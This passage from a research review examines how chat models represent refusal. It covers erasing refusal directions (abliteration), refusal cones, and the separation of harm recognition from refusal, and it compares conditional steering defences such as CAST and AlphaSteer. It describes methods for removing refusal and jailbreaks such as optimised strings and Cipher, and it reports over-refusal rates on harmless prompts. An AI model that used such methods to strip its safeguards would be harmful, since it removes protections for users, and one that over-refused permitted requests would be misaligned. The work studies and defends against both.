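- **More steering can mean less refusal.** In the models that had lost most of their refusals, Siu and colleagues found that higher strengths sometimes undid the benefit. An edited Gemma-2-9B gave more harmful answers at two and three times the lowest strength than it had without steering.
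- **The same vector has different effects on different prompts.** Before each attention step, the model rescales its activations according to their overall size. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of a fixed vector therefore depends on the prompt, so steering could in principle change the order of two prompts.
- **Some models decide over many tokens.** A reasoning model can change course while it writes its chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this disrupts simple steering of refusal in a small DeepSeek model.

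With these departures, fixed steering could sometimes improve discrimination, but there is no reason to expect them to favour safety. Researchers could test the toy model by checking whether, as the strength increases, the language model starts refusing prompts in the order of their original components along the direction. The toy model also predicts that steering toward refusal never turns a refusal into an answer. Joad and colleagues' results for weakly steered Llama fit this second prediction, since both refusal rates rose with every direction. Their results for Gemma seem to contradict it, because refusals of harmless prompts fell, but the uncertain baseline makes them hard to interpret.

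### Different standards of success

The way researchers choose prompts and define success also widens the measured gap between erasing a direction and adding one usefully. Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test prompts to leave out harmful ones that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This is reasonable for showing that a direction controls refusal, but it leaves out the disguised harmful prompts and alarming-sounding harmless prompts on which a safety method has to improve. Joad and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately made half of their test set prompts that the model got wrong.

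When adding the direction made a model refuse harmless prompts, Arditi and colleagues counted this as evidence that the direction controls refusal, while Joad and colleagues counted it as over-refusal. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether adding the direction works comes from the different aims of their experiments.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker can make several attempts and needs only one to succeed, while a defender has to block them all. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 88%. A defender who blocks each of 20 different attacks with an independent probability of 95% blocks all of them only 36% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate the difference. A defender also has to keep the model useful for everyone else. If someone damages their own copy while removing refusal,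 they bear the consequences themselves and can discard the edit.

Removing refusal looks less effective when judged by the standard a defender has to meet. In the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, it only partly worked on requests the models had consistently refused. Someone who wants an answer to one of these requests can ask again or keep trying other edits, as Young's automated search did. A defender can also search for a good steering vector, but has to choose one before seeing the attacks.

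## What does the contrast show about how safety behaviour is represented?

In several chat models, recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it are partly separate steps. Many kinds of harmful request lead to refusal through a few shared directions, so erasing those directions can stop the refusals even if the model still recognises the harm. The evidence shows that no single direction holds everything a model has learned about safety, but not how many directions control refusal.

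### Three accounts of refusal

Researchers have proposed three main accounts of how chat models represent refusal. They make different predictions about the two interventions:

| Account | Erasing one direction | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Single switch: one direction controls every refusal | Stops all refusals, and erasing further directions changes nothing | Causes refusal only if the vector points partly along the switch |
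| Several directions: each contributes to refusal | Stops some refusals, and erasing more directions stops more | Several unrelated vectors each cause refusal |
| Chain: the model recognises harm, then decides to refuse | Stops refusals, but the model still recognises harm | Pushing on recognition changes the model's judgement, while pushing on the decision changes only its answer |

The chain account is compatible with either the single-switch or the several-direction account. Those two disagree about how many directions control refusal, while the chain account concerns what happens before the model refuses, and that chain could end in one direction or several.

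Over-refusal from uniform steering is consistent with all three accounts, because uniform steering pushes the model toward refusal on harmless prompts too. Experiments that erase directions or measure what the model recognises are better for distinguishing between the accounts.

### What a successful erasure shows

Suppose a model has separate detectors for fraud, weapons and harassment. Each active detector adds 6 units to a common refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 4. Erasing that direction stops every refusal but leaves all three detectors unchanged.

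Suppose another model has a single harm detector, whose output lies entirely along the refusal direction. Erasing that direction stops every refusal in this model too, but it also deletes the only record that the request was harmful. The two models respond identically to harmful requests, so we can't tell them apart by their refusal rates.

A successful erasure therefore shows that refusal has a bottleneck, a direction that the signal must pass along to affect the answer. It doesn't show that the model stores its information about harm there. It also doesn't locate the bottleneck in a particular layer, since Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter has to measure something other than refusal, such as whether the model still classifies the request as harmful.

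### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found many directions whose erasure effectively removes refusal. If refusal had a single switch, there should be only one. They searched for these directions by optimisation rather than by computing a difference in means. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

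They then searched for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the vectors b₁ to b_N have length one and are at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. If the search succeeds, every vector in the region controls refusal, including all the mixtures of the original arrows.

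Wollschläger and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families by sampling 256 vectors from each cone and erasing them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model. But as they added dimensions, more of the sampled vectors had little effect, and this happened faster in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

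A single refusal direction does not easily explain a five-dimensional cone. Suppose the whole refusal signal lies along one direction s, with length one. Erasing a unit vector b removes a share (b·s)² of that signal. For five vectors at right angles to each other, these shares add up to at most 1, so the average share is at most 20%. In the toy model with a threshold of 4, removing 20% would lower a harmful prompt's component from 6 to 4.8, and the model would still refuse.

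But this argument covers only one layer. Erasing a direction early in the model can change what later layers compute, so erasing any of several vectors could interfere with the same switch in different ways.

### Orthogonal is not the same as independent

Two directions can be orthogonal, meaning at right angles, without being separate mechanisms. Erasing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the model, but can weaken that component in later layers. Suppose that an activation has the coordinates (6, 2), and that a later layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. The second coordinate becomes 5, but if someone erases the first coordinate beforehand, the second stays at 2.

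Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, and erasing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ erased, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here x is the model's activation, and the cosine measures how strongly it expresses a direction.

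By penalising violations of this condition during the search, they found several directions that barely affected each other or the difference in means. Erasing any one of these directions made the models answer harmful requests significantly more often than erasing a random vector, although each new direction tended to work less well than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of the directions together kept raising the attack success rate, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from erasing the difference in means. Erasing several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

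This is the best evidence against a single switch, because the effects of a single switch shouldn't add up like this. It is less clear whether the directions are separate parts of the model's own decision. Optimisation finds vectors that change the model's behaviour when an experimenter intervenes, but the model may not use them otherwise. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all of them to produce the same target answers, which they had generated using the original difference in means.

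To test whether text alone could affect one of these directions, they optimised strings to lower it when added to a harmful request. The strings did lower it, and 36% of the attacks worked, about the same success rate as erasing the direction. But the optimisation also rewarded agreeing to the request, which may explain some of that success.

The optimised vectors also improved steering toward refusal. At any given level of over-refusal on XSTest, adding an optimised vector produced more refusals of harmful prompts than adding the difference in means. That shouldn't happen in the toy threshold model, where every fixed vector produces the same trade-off. The choice of vector therefore affects the trade-off, at least a little, but doesn't remove it.

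### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The difference in means compares harmful requests a model refuses with harmless requests it answers, so it can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), separated the two by including the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused.

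One study compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for requests that the model answers. Activations for harmless requests that the model refused first resembled those for other harmless requests, then those for requests that the model refuses. The activations therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the end of the request and mainly the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

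Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, according to their slides. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate alone couldn't show whether the two had different roles. For a better test, the experimenters followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". These were the typical answers:

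| Request | Unsteered | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful (making a bomb) | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction altered the model's answer about the cake, as a change of judgement would. If the direction had only triggered refusal, the answer should have stayed "No".

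The refusal direction's effect on the harmful request is harder to interpret. The direction may favour negative words in general. This is simpler than supposing that a push toward refusal made the model classify bombs as harmless. In a forum discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a commenter noted that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words directly. The test therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't show that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged.

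The same post reports that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. The example with three detectors would produce this pattern inside a model, because different signs of harm lead to a common response.

### What can survive removal

At least one method of removing refusal can leave a model's recognition of harm largely intact. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left their internal signal of harmfulness largely unchanged. Some jailbreaks also lowered the refusal signal without lowering the harmfulness signal much.

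This makes the signal useful for detection. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier that judges a request by whether its activation is closer to the group of harmful or harmless requests. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. Persuasion was one of their classifier's best cases, and the two were competitive overall.

The result comes from fine-tuning, not directional ablation, so it doesn't prove that abliterated models still recognise harmful requests. The geometry suggests that much of this recognition should survive. With a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the two directions, erasing the refusal direction would directly remove only 1% (0.1²) of a signal along the harmfulness direction. But even orthogonal directions can affect each other in later layers, so the geometry isn't proof either. Young's observation that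 edited models often add disclaimers to harmful answers also suggests that recognition survives, although a model could have learned to write disclaimers without judging the request. A more direct test would ask models Zhao and colleagues' question about harm before and after the erasure, while also measuring the harmfulness signal.

A model can also keep producing a harmful answer while its activations contain information that would identify the answer as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the activations there. The further the answer had gone, the easier it was to separate harmful answers from harmless ones at these tokens. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

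Sometimes the refusal signal doesn't form in the first place. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. When the models had to write out an answer, the probability of a refusal grew gradually across the layers. When they had to answer with a single letter, they settled on one in the middle layers and almost never refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, questions that the model usually refused when asked for a written answer had a cosine similarity of 0.11–0.12 with the refusal direction in that format, but only about 0.04 in the letter format, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

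How often a model refused a written question was also not significantly related to whether it chose the right letter. The model's knowledge of a hazardous subject is therefore separate from its refusal to discuss it, so a low refusal signal doesn't mean the model failed to understand the subject. The competing-processes explanation has weaker support. Disabling the attention heads that favoured answer letters raised the probability of a refusal word in Llama only from below 1% to about 5%, and the effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B.

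### Not knowing and not being willing

Models also refuse questions they don't know the answer to, so a chain that starts with recognising harm can't explain every refusal. To compare the two kinds, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* uses 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number and another for a real person's private number. Each has a similarly worded counterpart that the model should answer. The researchers subtracted each answerable prompt's activation from its counterpart's, then averaged the differences for each kind of refusal to get one direction for missing knowledge and one for safety.

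In six models (three chat models and three fine-tuned versions of them), the cosine similarity between these directions peaked at 0.70–0.79. Joad and colleagues had found a similarity of 0.13 between the directions for general harmful requests and incomplete ones in Gemma-2-9B. The matched prompts may partly explain the higher similarity, because they cancel differences in topic and wording that would otherwise make two refusal directions look less alike. Incomplete requests also differ slightly from unanswerable ones.

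The paper also reports that each direction, taken as a unit vector, has a projection of 0.92–0.95 onto a common direction halfway between them. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine similarity, c, because the projection is always √((1 + c)/2). Even two unrelated directions at right angles would each have a projection of 0.71.

A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable counterparts was 80–86% accurate on the prompts about missing knowledge. A classifier trained on the missing-knowledge prompts was only 58–63% accurate on the safety prompts, where chance is 50%. Differences between the two kinds of refusal became prominent only in the last layers. The paper's interpretation is that a shared mechanism first triggers refusal, and the specific reason is determined afterwards.

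This fits the finding that erasing a safety direction leaves many other refusals in place. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.75, so erasing one leaves 44% of the other's squared length, which may be enough for the model to decline. But the prompt set includes only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so it leaves out the borderline cases where the two kinds of refusal might interact differently.

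### Refusals that become deflections

The way a model refuses can change while its decision stays the same. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. Gemma-2-9B declined both, but it tended to cite harm when declining the harmful requests and its nature as a language model when declining the questions about itself.

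Adding the direction for harmful requests while the model answered questions about itself made it mention danger and illegality more often, though it still declined more than 80% of the time. Such terms rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1–2.2 with a random vector of the same size. The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. The direction for harmful requests therefore carries some of the wording of a refusal as well as the tendency to refuse.

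Khindkar and Povarova also removed 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with questions about the model itself. A phrase-based classifier counted refusals of these questions falling from 100% to 35%, which looks like a fairly successful removal. But another model, acting as a judge, distinguished outright refusals from deflections, where the model avoids the question without formally declining:

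| Answer to questions about itself | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

Most of the refusals that disappeared became deflections, and the model complied only slightly more often than before. So an intervention can remove the usual wording of a refusal without making the model do what the user asked.

Ablation can still make a model comply with harmful requests instead of deflecting them. When Khindkar and Povarova removed features associated with those requests, refusals fell from 100% to 55%, and the judge found a clear increase in compliance. A harm classifier also rated most answers from Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama 3 model as unsafe. The test sets here had only 10–20 prompts per category, so a single prompt can change a percentage by 5 points or more.

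### Why so much passes through one direction

Training data may explain part of the bottleneck. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the fact that refusals in training sets often begin with the same words. Suppose that the model is learning to start a refusal with the word k. A training step on that word pushes the activation in the last layer toward

w(k) − (average of all word vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions)

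where w(k) is the vector that the model uses to score the word k. If every refusal starts with "I", then w(k) is the same for fraud, weapons and harassment. Training pushes all of these requests in a similar direction, even if the model originally represented them quite differently.

Labunets measures the concentration of a set of vectors by its stable rank:

stable rank = (total squared length of the vectors) / (the largest part of that total along any one direction)

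The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 4 if they are spread equally over four perpendicular directions. For the opening words themselves, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 when every refusal starts the same way and 16 when there are 16 equally common openings.

Labunets compared individual harmful prompts with the average harmless prompt in OLMo-2-1B, a small open-weight model. Across 60 prompts, the differences had a stable rank of about 1–3, so the refusal signal was concentrated in a few directions. Small training steps on refusals produced changes that had a similar stable rank and pointed partly along the refusal direction.

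The most direct test varied the training data. Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words, and compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings raised the stable rank and made it less effective to erase the difference in means. Labunets had computed each direction from the same questions used to test it, so the weaker effect can't be due to a direction failing to generalize to new prompts.

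This suggests that the bottleneck comes partly from uniform training data and isn't inherent to refusal. But the evidence comes from only one model with a billion parameters and an attack that erases a single direction. An attacker could erase several, and Labunets doesn't expect varied refusals to be a complete defence. Other work on training models to resist the removal of refusal also tries to spread out or hide the refusal signal.

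### The first few tokens

Uniform openings matter more if safety training mostly affects the beginning of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which compares base and chat versions of Gemma and Llama 2, finds that it often does. Training makes the model likely to start with a refusal but does much less to change how it continues once it has started to answer.

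The first-token account would help explain why erasing a direction is so effective, since the edit only has to stop the model from starting a refusal. Xiong and colleagues explained the side effects of steering vectors in much the same way. Together with *Any-Depth Alignment*, the first-token account suggests that a model can detect harm throughout an answer but has learned to act on it mainly at the start.

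The training method affects how far into a response the effect of safety training extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on pairs of better and worse answers with a staged version. Across three models, the average suppression of tokens 20–100 in 200 unsafe answers was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. Staged training also made the models harder to attack by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer. Shallow safety training is therefore common but not inevitable. These results don't show whether training that reaches deeper into the answer also makes refusal harder to erase.

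This account must change for reasoning models, because the decision to refuse may come long before the first words of the final answer.

### Refusal before safety training

Safety training may also strengthen a mechanism the model already has. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) found that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, while the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

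In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model's refusal direction also worked in the base model. Adding it produced more refusals, and erasing it removed most of the refusals the base model already made. In the older LLaMA 1 7B, adding a refusal direction to the base model also produced more refusals, but erasing one made little difference.

These may not strictly be base models. Qwen's and Gemma's developers filtered their training text, which may have included conversations written by other chatbots, with refusals among them. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its training text predates ChatGPT's release. Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public collection of text, is also a better test. It refused 13% of the requests, but when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often with replies that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Base models can therefore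 imitate an assistant that refuses, but how often they do depends heavily on the prompt.

Labunets found almost no refusals in the base version of OLMo-2-1B, and erasing its difference-in-means direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, erasing the direction did reduce refusals, and it removed more of them in versions with further training. So safety training seems to strengthen an existing refusal direction in some models and to create most of it in others. Where the direction exists before safety training, the uniform wording of safety examples can't be its only cause, although repetitive refusals in the pretraining text could have had a similar effect.

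### Which accounts remain

The evidence rules out a strict single switch as a general account of refusal. The effects of independent directions add up, refusals for other reasons survive when a safety direction is erased, and one newer OLMo model kept most of its refusals after a refined single-direction edit. A weaker version remains plausible: many chat models from 2024 may have one dominant direction and several less important ones. Refusal may instead be spread more evenly over a cone, with the difference in means happening to capture much of it. The cone experiments show which interventions work, but their results are compatible with both possibilities.

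The evidence also counts against treating the refusal direction as the model's concept of harm, because another direction fits that description better in the three model families that Zhao and colleagues studied. To that extent the chain account is well supported, but the steps between recognition and refusal are still unclear. The chain must also have more than one starting point, because a model can also refuse when it lacks knowledge.

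The chain also explains why removing refusal is easier than steering toward safety. Erasing the refusal direction blocks a late step that many kinds of harmful request share. Adding the direction acts on the same late step, so it bypasses the model's recognition of harm, which could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering every prompt along the harmfulness direction doesn't solve this, because it makes models treat harmless requests as harmful, as Zhao and colleagues found. The harmfulness signal is more useful for deciding when to intervene.

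### Honesty and other traits

Generalising from refusal to other safety-relevant traits is risky. Refusal is unusual because training rewards nearly the same response to a very wide range of requests, often with the same opening words. If that uniformity helps create the bottleneck, there is less reason to expect one for honesty. A true answer and a lie can begin with the same words, and telling them apart requires knowing what the model represents as true. Labunets leaves open whether other general traits have the same geometry as refusal. Braun and colleagues found that some of the 36 traits they tested were much easier to steer than others, which is another reason for caution.

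Experiments on refusal provide a little evidence about honesty. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which could mean that refusal and truthfulness share a mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues repeated this test on seven models and found that erasing the difference-in-means direction lowered scores by an average of 5.6 points, while erasing their optimised direction lowered them by 3.1. Much of the apparent link therefore came from the choice of vector. The remaining drop could still reflect a shared mechanism, but TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model would deliberately deceive someone.

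An abliterated model could therefore answer every harmful request and still be as honest as the original, while making a model's refusals impossible to remove would not necessarily stop it from lying. To test whether honesty has a bottleneck, researchers would need to erase candidate directions in situations where the model has a reason to deceive and where researchers know what it represents as true.

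## Can steering that acts only when needed protect a model?

Conditional steering can make a model refuse many more harmful requests, with much less over-refusal than uniform steering. Its main weakness is in detecting when steering is needed. Some methods miss disguised requests, and others steer on ordinary mathematics questions. A host can enforce conditional steering on all its users, but people who run the weights themselves can leave it out.

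### A switch for refusal

A fixed vector can't separate disguised harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, so a selective method needs a second signal. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use that signal as a switch. Their method, CAST, has two vectors. The behaviour vector v pushes the model toward refusal, and the condition vector c indicates whether a prompt is harmful:

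x becomes x + α·v if s(x) > θ, and otherwise stays the same

Here s(x) is the cosine similarity between the activation x and its projection on c, α is the steering strength and θ is a threshold. An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and whether to steer when s(x) is above or below it. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, the best rule was to steer when s(x) at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

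To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows refusal rates before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
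| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B without steering refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST therefore brought three models with weaker refusal to roughly the level of a model with more safety training.

The same switch can enforce narrower rules. Lee and colleagues reversed the comparison to make a model refuse everything except one topic, such as health. This worked better for topics that differ clearly from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech was easier than restricting it to legal opinions.

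The main test took its harmless prompts from Alpaca, the same dataset that supplied the harmless examples for the condition vector. This made the test easier, because a detector could do well by recognising Alpaca's style without being able to recognise harmless prompts in general. Later results are consistent with this. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three other models, the steered models scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks. Without steering, the same models had scored 44–67% on the harder benchmark and 79–96% on the easier one.

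Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, found almost the same collapse, with scores of 0.4–3.0%. When they plotted the detector's signal for Llama-3.1-8B, many mathematics questions fell on the side of the threshold that triggers steering.

CAST can also fail to steer when needed. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST's official implementation checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt, so it can't respond to harm that first appears in the answer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that CAST often didn't activate in tests on toxic text, especially in the small Gemma 2 2B. Raising the steering strength doesn't help if the prompt never triggers steering.

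### A matrix instead of a threshold

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues developed, calculates a different steering vector for each prompt from the activation itself:

x becomes x + λΔx

The number λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix. Sheng and colleagues find a matrix that meets AlphaSteer's two requirements (no steering on harmless prompts, the refusal vector r on harmful ones) in three steps:

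1. They collect activations from many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and look for directions in which these activations have no component. These directions form the null space of H_b. They are the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero.
2. They build a projection matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, so that P H_b = 0. They then write Δ as M P. Whatever M is, Δ gives zero on the harmless activations.
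3. They choose M by regression, so that the harmful activations H_m produce the refusal vector. This means minimising ‖M P H_m − R‖² + α‖M P‖², where every column of R is r. The second term keeps the matrix small, so that it doesn't fit the training prompts too closely.

The regression has an exact solution, so the language model needs no further training. Real activations rarely have a component of exactly zero in any direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. As a result, the steering on harmless prompts is small but not absent.

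Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the third is always 0 for harmless prompts. P then keeps only the third coordinate. If harmful training prompts have a 2 there and the refusal vector is (5, 0, 0), the regression learns to add 2.5 times the third coordinate to the first (ignoring the second term). A harmless prompt at (3, 1, 0) doesn't move, while a harmful one at (2, 5, 2) moves to (7, 5, 2). A disguised request with a third coordinate of 0.4 moves by only 1, which may be too little to cause a refusal. If the disguise lowers that coordinate to 0, the request doesn't move.

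Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on 100 harmful questions, each disguised with seven kinds of jailbreak. Each cell in the table shows the average share of attacks the model resisted, followed by its average score on four tests of usefulness: answering harmless XSTest prompts, following general instructions and solving two sets of math problems.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
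|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48% / 67% | 21% / 78% | 25% / 64% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% / 29% | 100% / 20% | 99% / 2% |
| CAST | 81% / 30% | 67% / 30% | 73% / 25% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77% / 64% | 47% / 64% | 44% / 53% |
| Surgical | 83% / 59% | 80% / 54% | 42% / 59% |
| Circuit Breaker | 84% / 44% | 87% / 34% | 70% / 58% |
| AlphaSteer | 92% / 67% | 97% / 76% | 98% / 62% |

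Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical refine the refusal vector but still apply it to every prompt. Circuit Breaker is another activation-based defence. AlphaSteer resisted more attacks on average than any of the other selective or refined methods, and its usefulness scores stayed within 2 points of the unsteered models'. For Gemma, the published averages for Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical are higher than their results on the individual attacks imply.

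AlphaSteer's worst result was against the Cipher attack, in which the user and the model communicate in code. Llama resisted only 63% of these attempts with AlphaSteer, but all of them when the refusal vector was added to every prompt. The vector was strong enough to stop the attack, so the matrix must have added too little of it to some of the encoded requests. This is the same weakness as in the three-coordinate example, where disguising a request reduces the signal that the steering depends on.

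### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

*PatchBench* independently tests AlphaSteer and CAST. It also tests AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength for each prompt using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. For each of four models, the researchers used 50 harmful requests that the model had answered in usable detail. For each request, another language model wrote ten similar harmless prompts and 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Five of the harmless prompts copied the structure of the harmful request, and five reused its alarming words.

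Each cell shows the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of harmless ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40% / 1% | 32% / 1% | 31% / 3% | 18% / 1% |
| Uniform steering | 96% / 33% | 90% / 37% | 88% / 52% | 87% / 72% |
| CAST | 83% / 18% | 68% / 9% | 82% / 29% | 59% / 23% |
| AdaSteer | 88% / 16% | 77% / 4% | 89% / 35% | 88% / 13% |
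| AlphaSteer | 93% / 6% | 73% / 4% | 88% / 26% | 66% / 5% |

These results are good evidence that a second signal helps. In every model, all three selective methods produced a wider gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts than uniform steering did. For example, Qwen's refusal rate with AlphaSteer was 3 points lower on harmful prompts and 27 points lower on harmless ones than with uniform steering.

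The side effects were larger than the earlier tests suggested. With each of the selective methods, Llama refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Most of the prompts it refused with AlphaSteer shared the harmful request's structure, and few shared its words. AlphaSteer's matrix had apparently learned to respond partly to structure. Sheng and colleagues' test on XSTest would probably miss this, because the harmless prompts in XSTest are alarming mainly in their wording.

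AlphaSteer lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.5–10.3 points and AdaSteer by 2.5–11.9, compared with 6.2–21.6 for uniform steering. CAST lowered them by at most 3.4 points, so the collapse in mathematics that other researchers found may depend on how they set its threshold. But a small drop in MMLU doesn't rule out over-refusal. CAST lowered Gemma's score by only half a point, yet raised its refusal rate on similar harmless prompts from 1% to 23%.

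### Where the detectors fail

Kwon and colleagues compared several selective methods on two models. One, SafeSwitch, uses a classifier trained on the model's internal states to decide when to turn on refusal. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B first, then Qwen2.5-7B. AltSteer is Kwon and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
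|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 74.6% / 82.9% | 93.6% / 96.8% |
| CAST | 0.4% / 1.1% | 87.6% / 93.2% |
| AdaSteer | 71.8% / 7.4% | 94.4% / 90.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 73.8% / 82.1% | 78.8% / 74.4% |
| AltSteer | 74.3% / 83.2% | 93.6% / 95.2% |

AdaSteer barely affected Llama's mathematical ability but nearly eliminated Qwen's. SafeSwitch preserved mathematical ability in both models but made them refuse many more harmless prompts that sound alarming. A developer who tested only one model or one kind of harmless prompt could easily miss these failures.

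Detectors based on harmfulness can also miss real attacks. Kwon and colleagues tested the classifier from the previous section that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They built it from one set of harmful prompts, and it missed many of the prompts in two other harmful sets.

AltSteer's detector measures refusal instead of harm. It calculates the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal vector at every layer, and turns steering on when the average is above zero. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the detector missed 23.5% of harmful requests in Llama and 19.4% in Qwen. It rarely flagged harmless requests, and 95.9% of the prompts it flagged in Llama were harmful.

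That last figure would be much lower in ordinary use, because about 39% of the test prompts were harmful. The published scores imply that the detector flagged about 2.1% of the harmless prompts. In the earlier example of a service receiving 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the detector would flag about 77 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. Most of the alarms would therefore be false, though a false alarm doesn't always lead to a refusal.

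Using the refusal signal as the trigger also creates a gap in protection. The signal is strongest when the model is already inclined to refuse, and some jailbreaks work by weakening it. These jailbreaks could make the model less likely to refuse and the steering less likely to turn on. A harmfulness signal may survive them, but it has to work across more subjects than the current detectors do.

### Constructive answers and images

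When its detector flags a request, AltSteer tries to make the model explain the problem and offer a safe alternative as well as refuse. It pushes the model strongly toward refusal at first, then weakens that push as the answer continues. Meanwhile, it strengthens a second vector, which represents the difference between explained and bare refusals.

In Llama, the share of harmful requests that received a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. Unsafe alternatives, which contained harmful material, also rose from about 2% to 13% of all answers to harmful requests. This happened because the share of answers offering any alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, and the share of those alternatives that were unsafe rose from 8.6% to 18.0%.

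Qwen already offered safe alternatives in 84.3% of its answers, and AltSteer left this almost unchanged at 83.1%. AltSteer therefore improves how some models refuse, but these results don't support using it to prevent harmful answers.

Conditional steering can also work on images, using a refusal direction found from text alone. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) push an activation further toward refusal if it already leans that way, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

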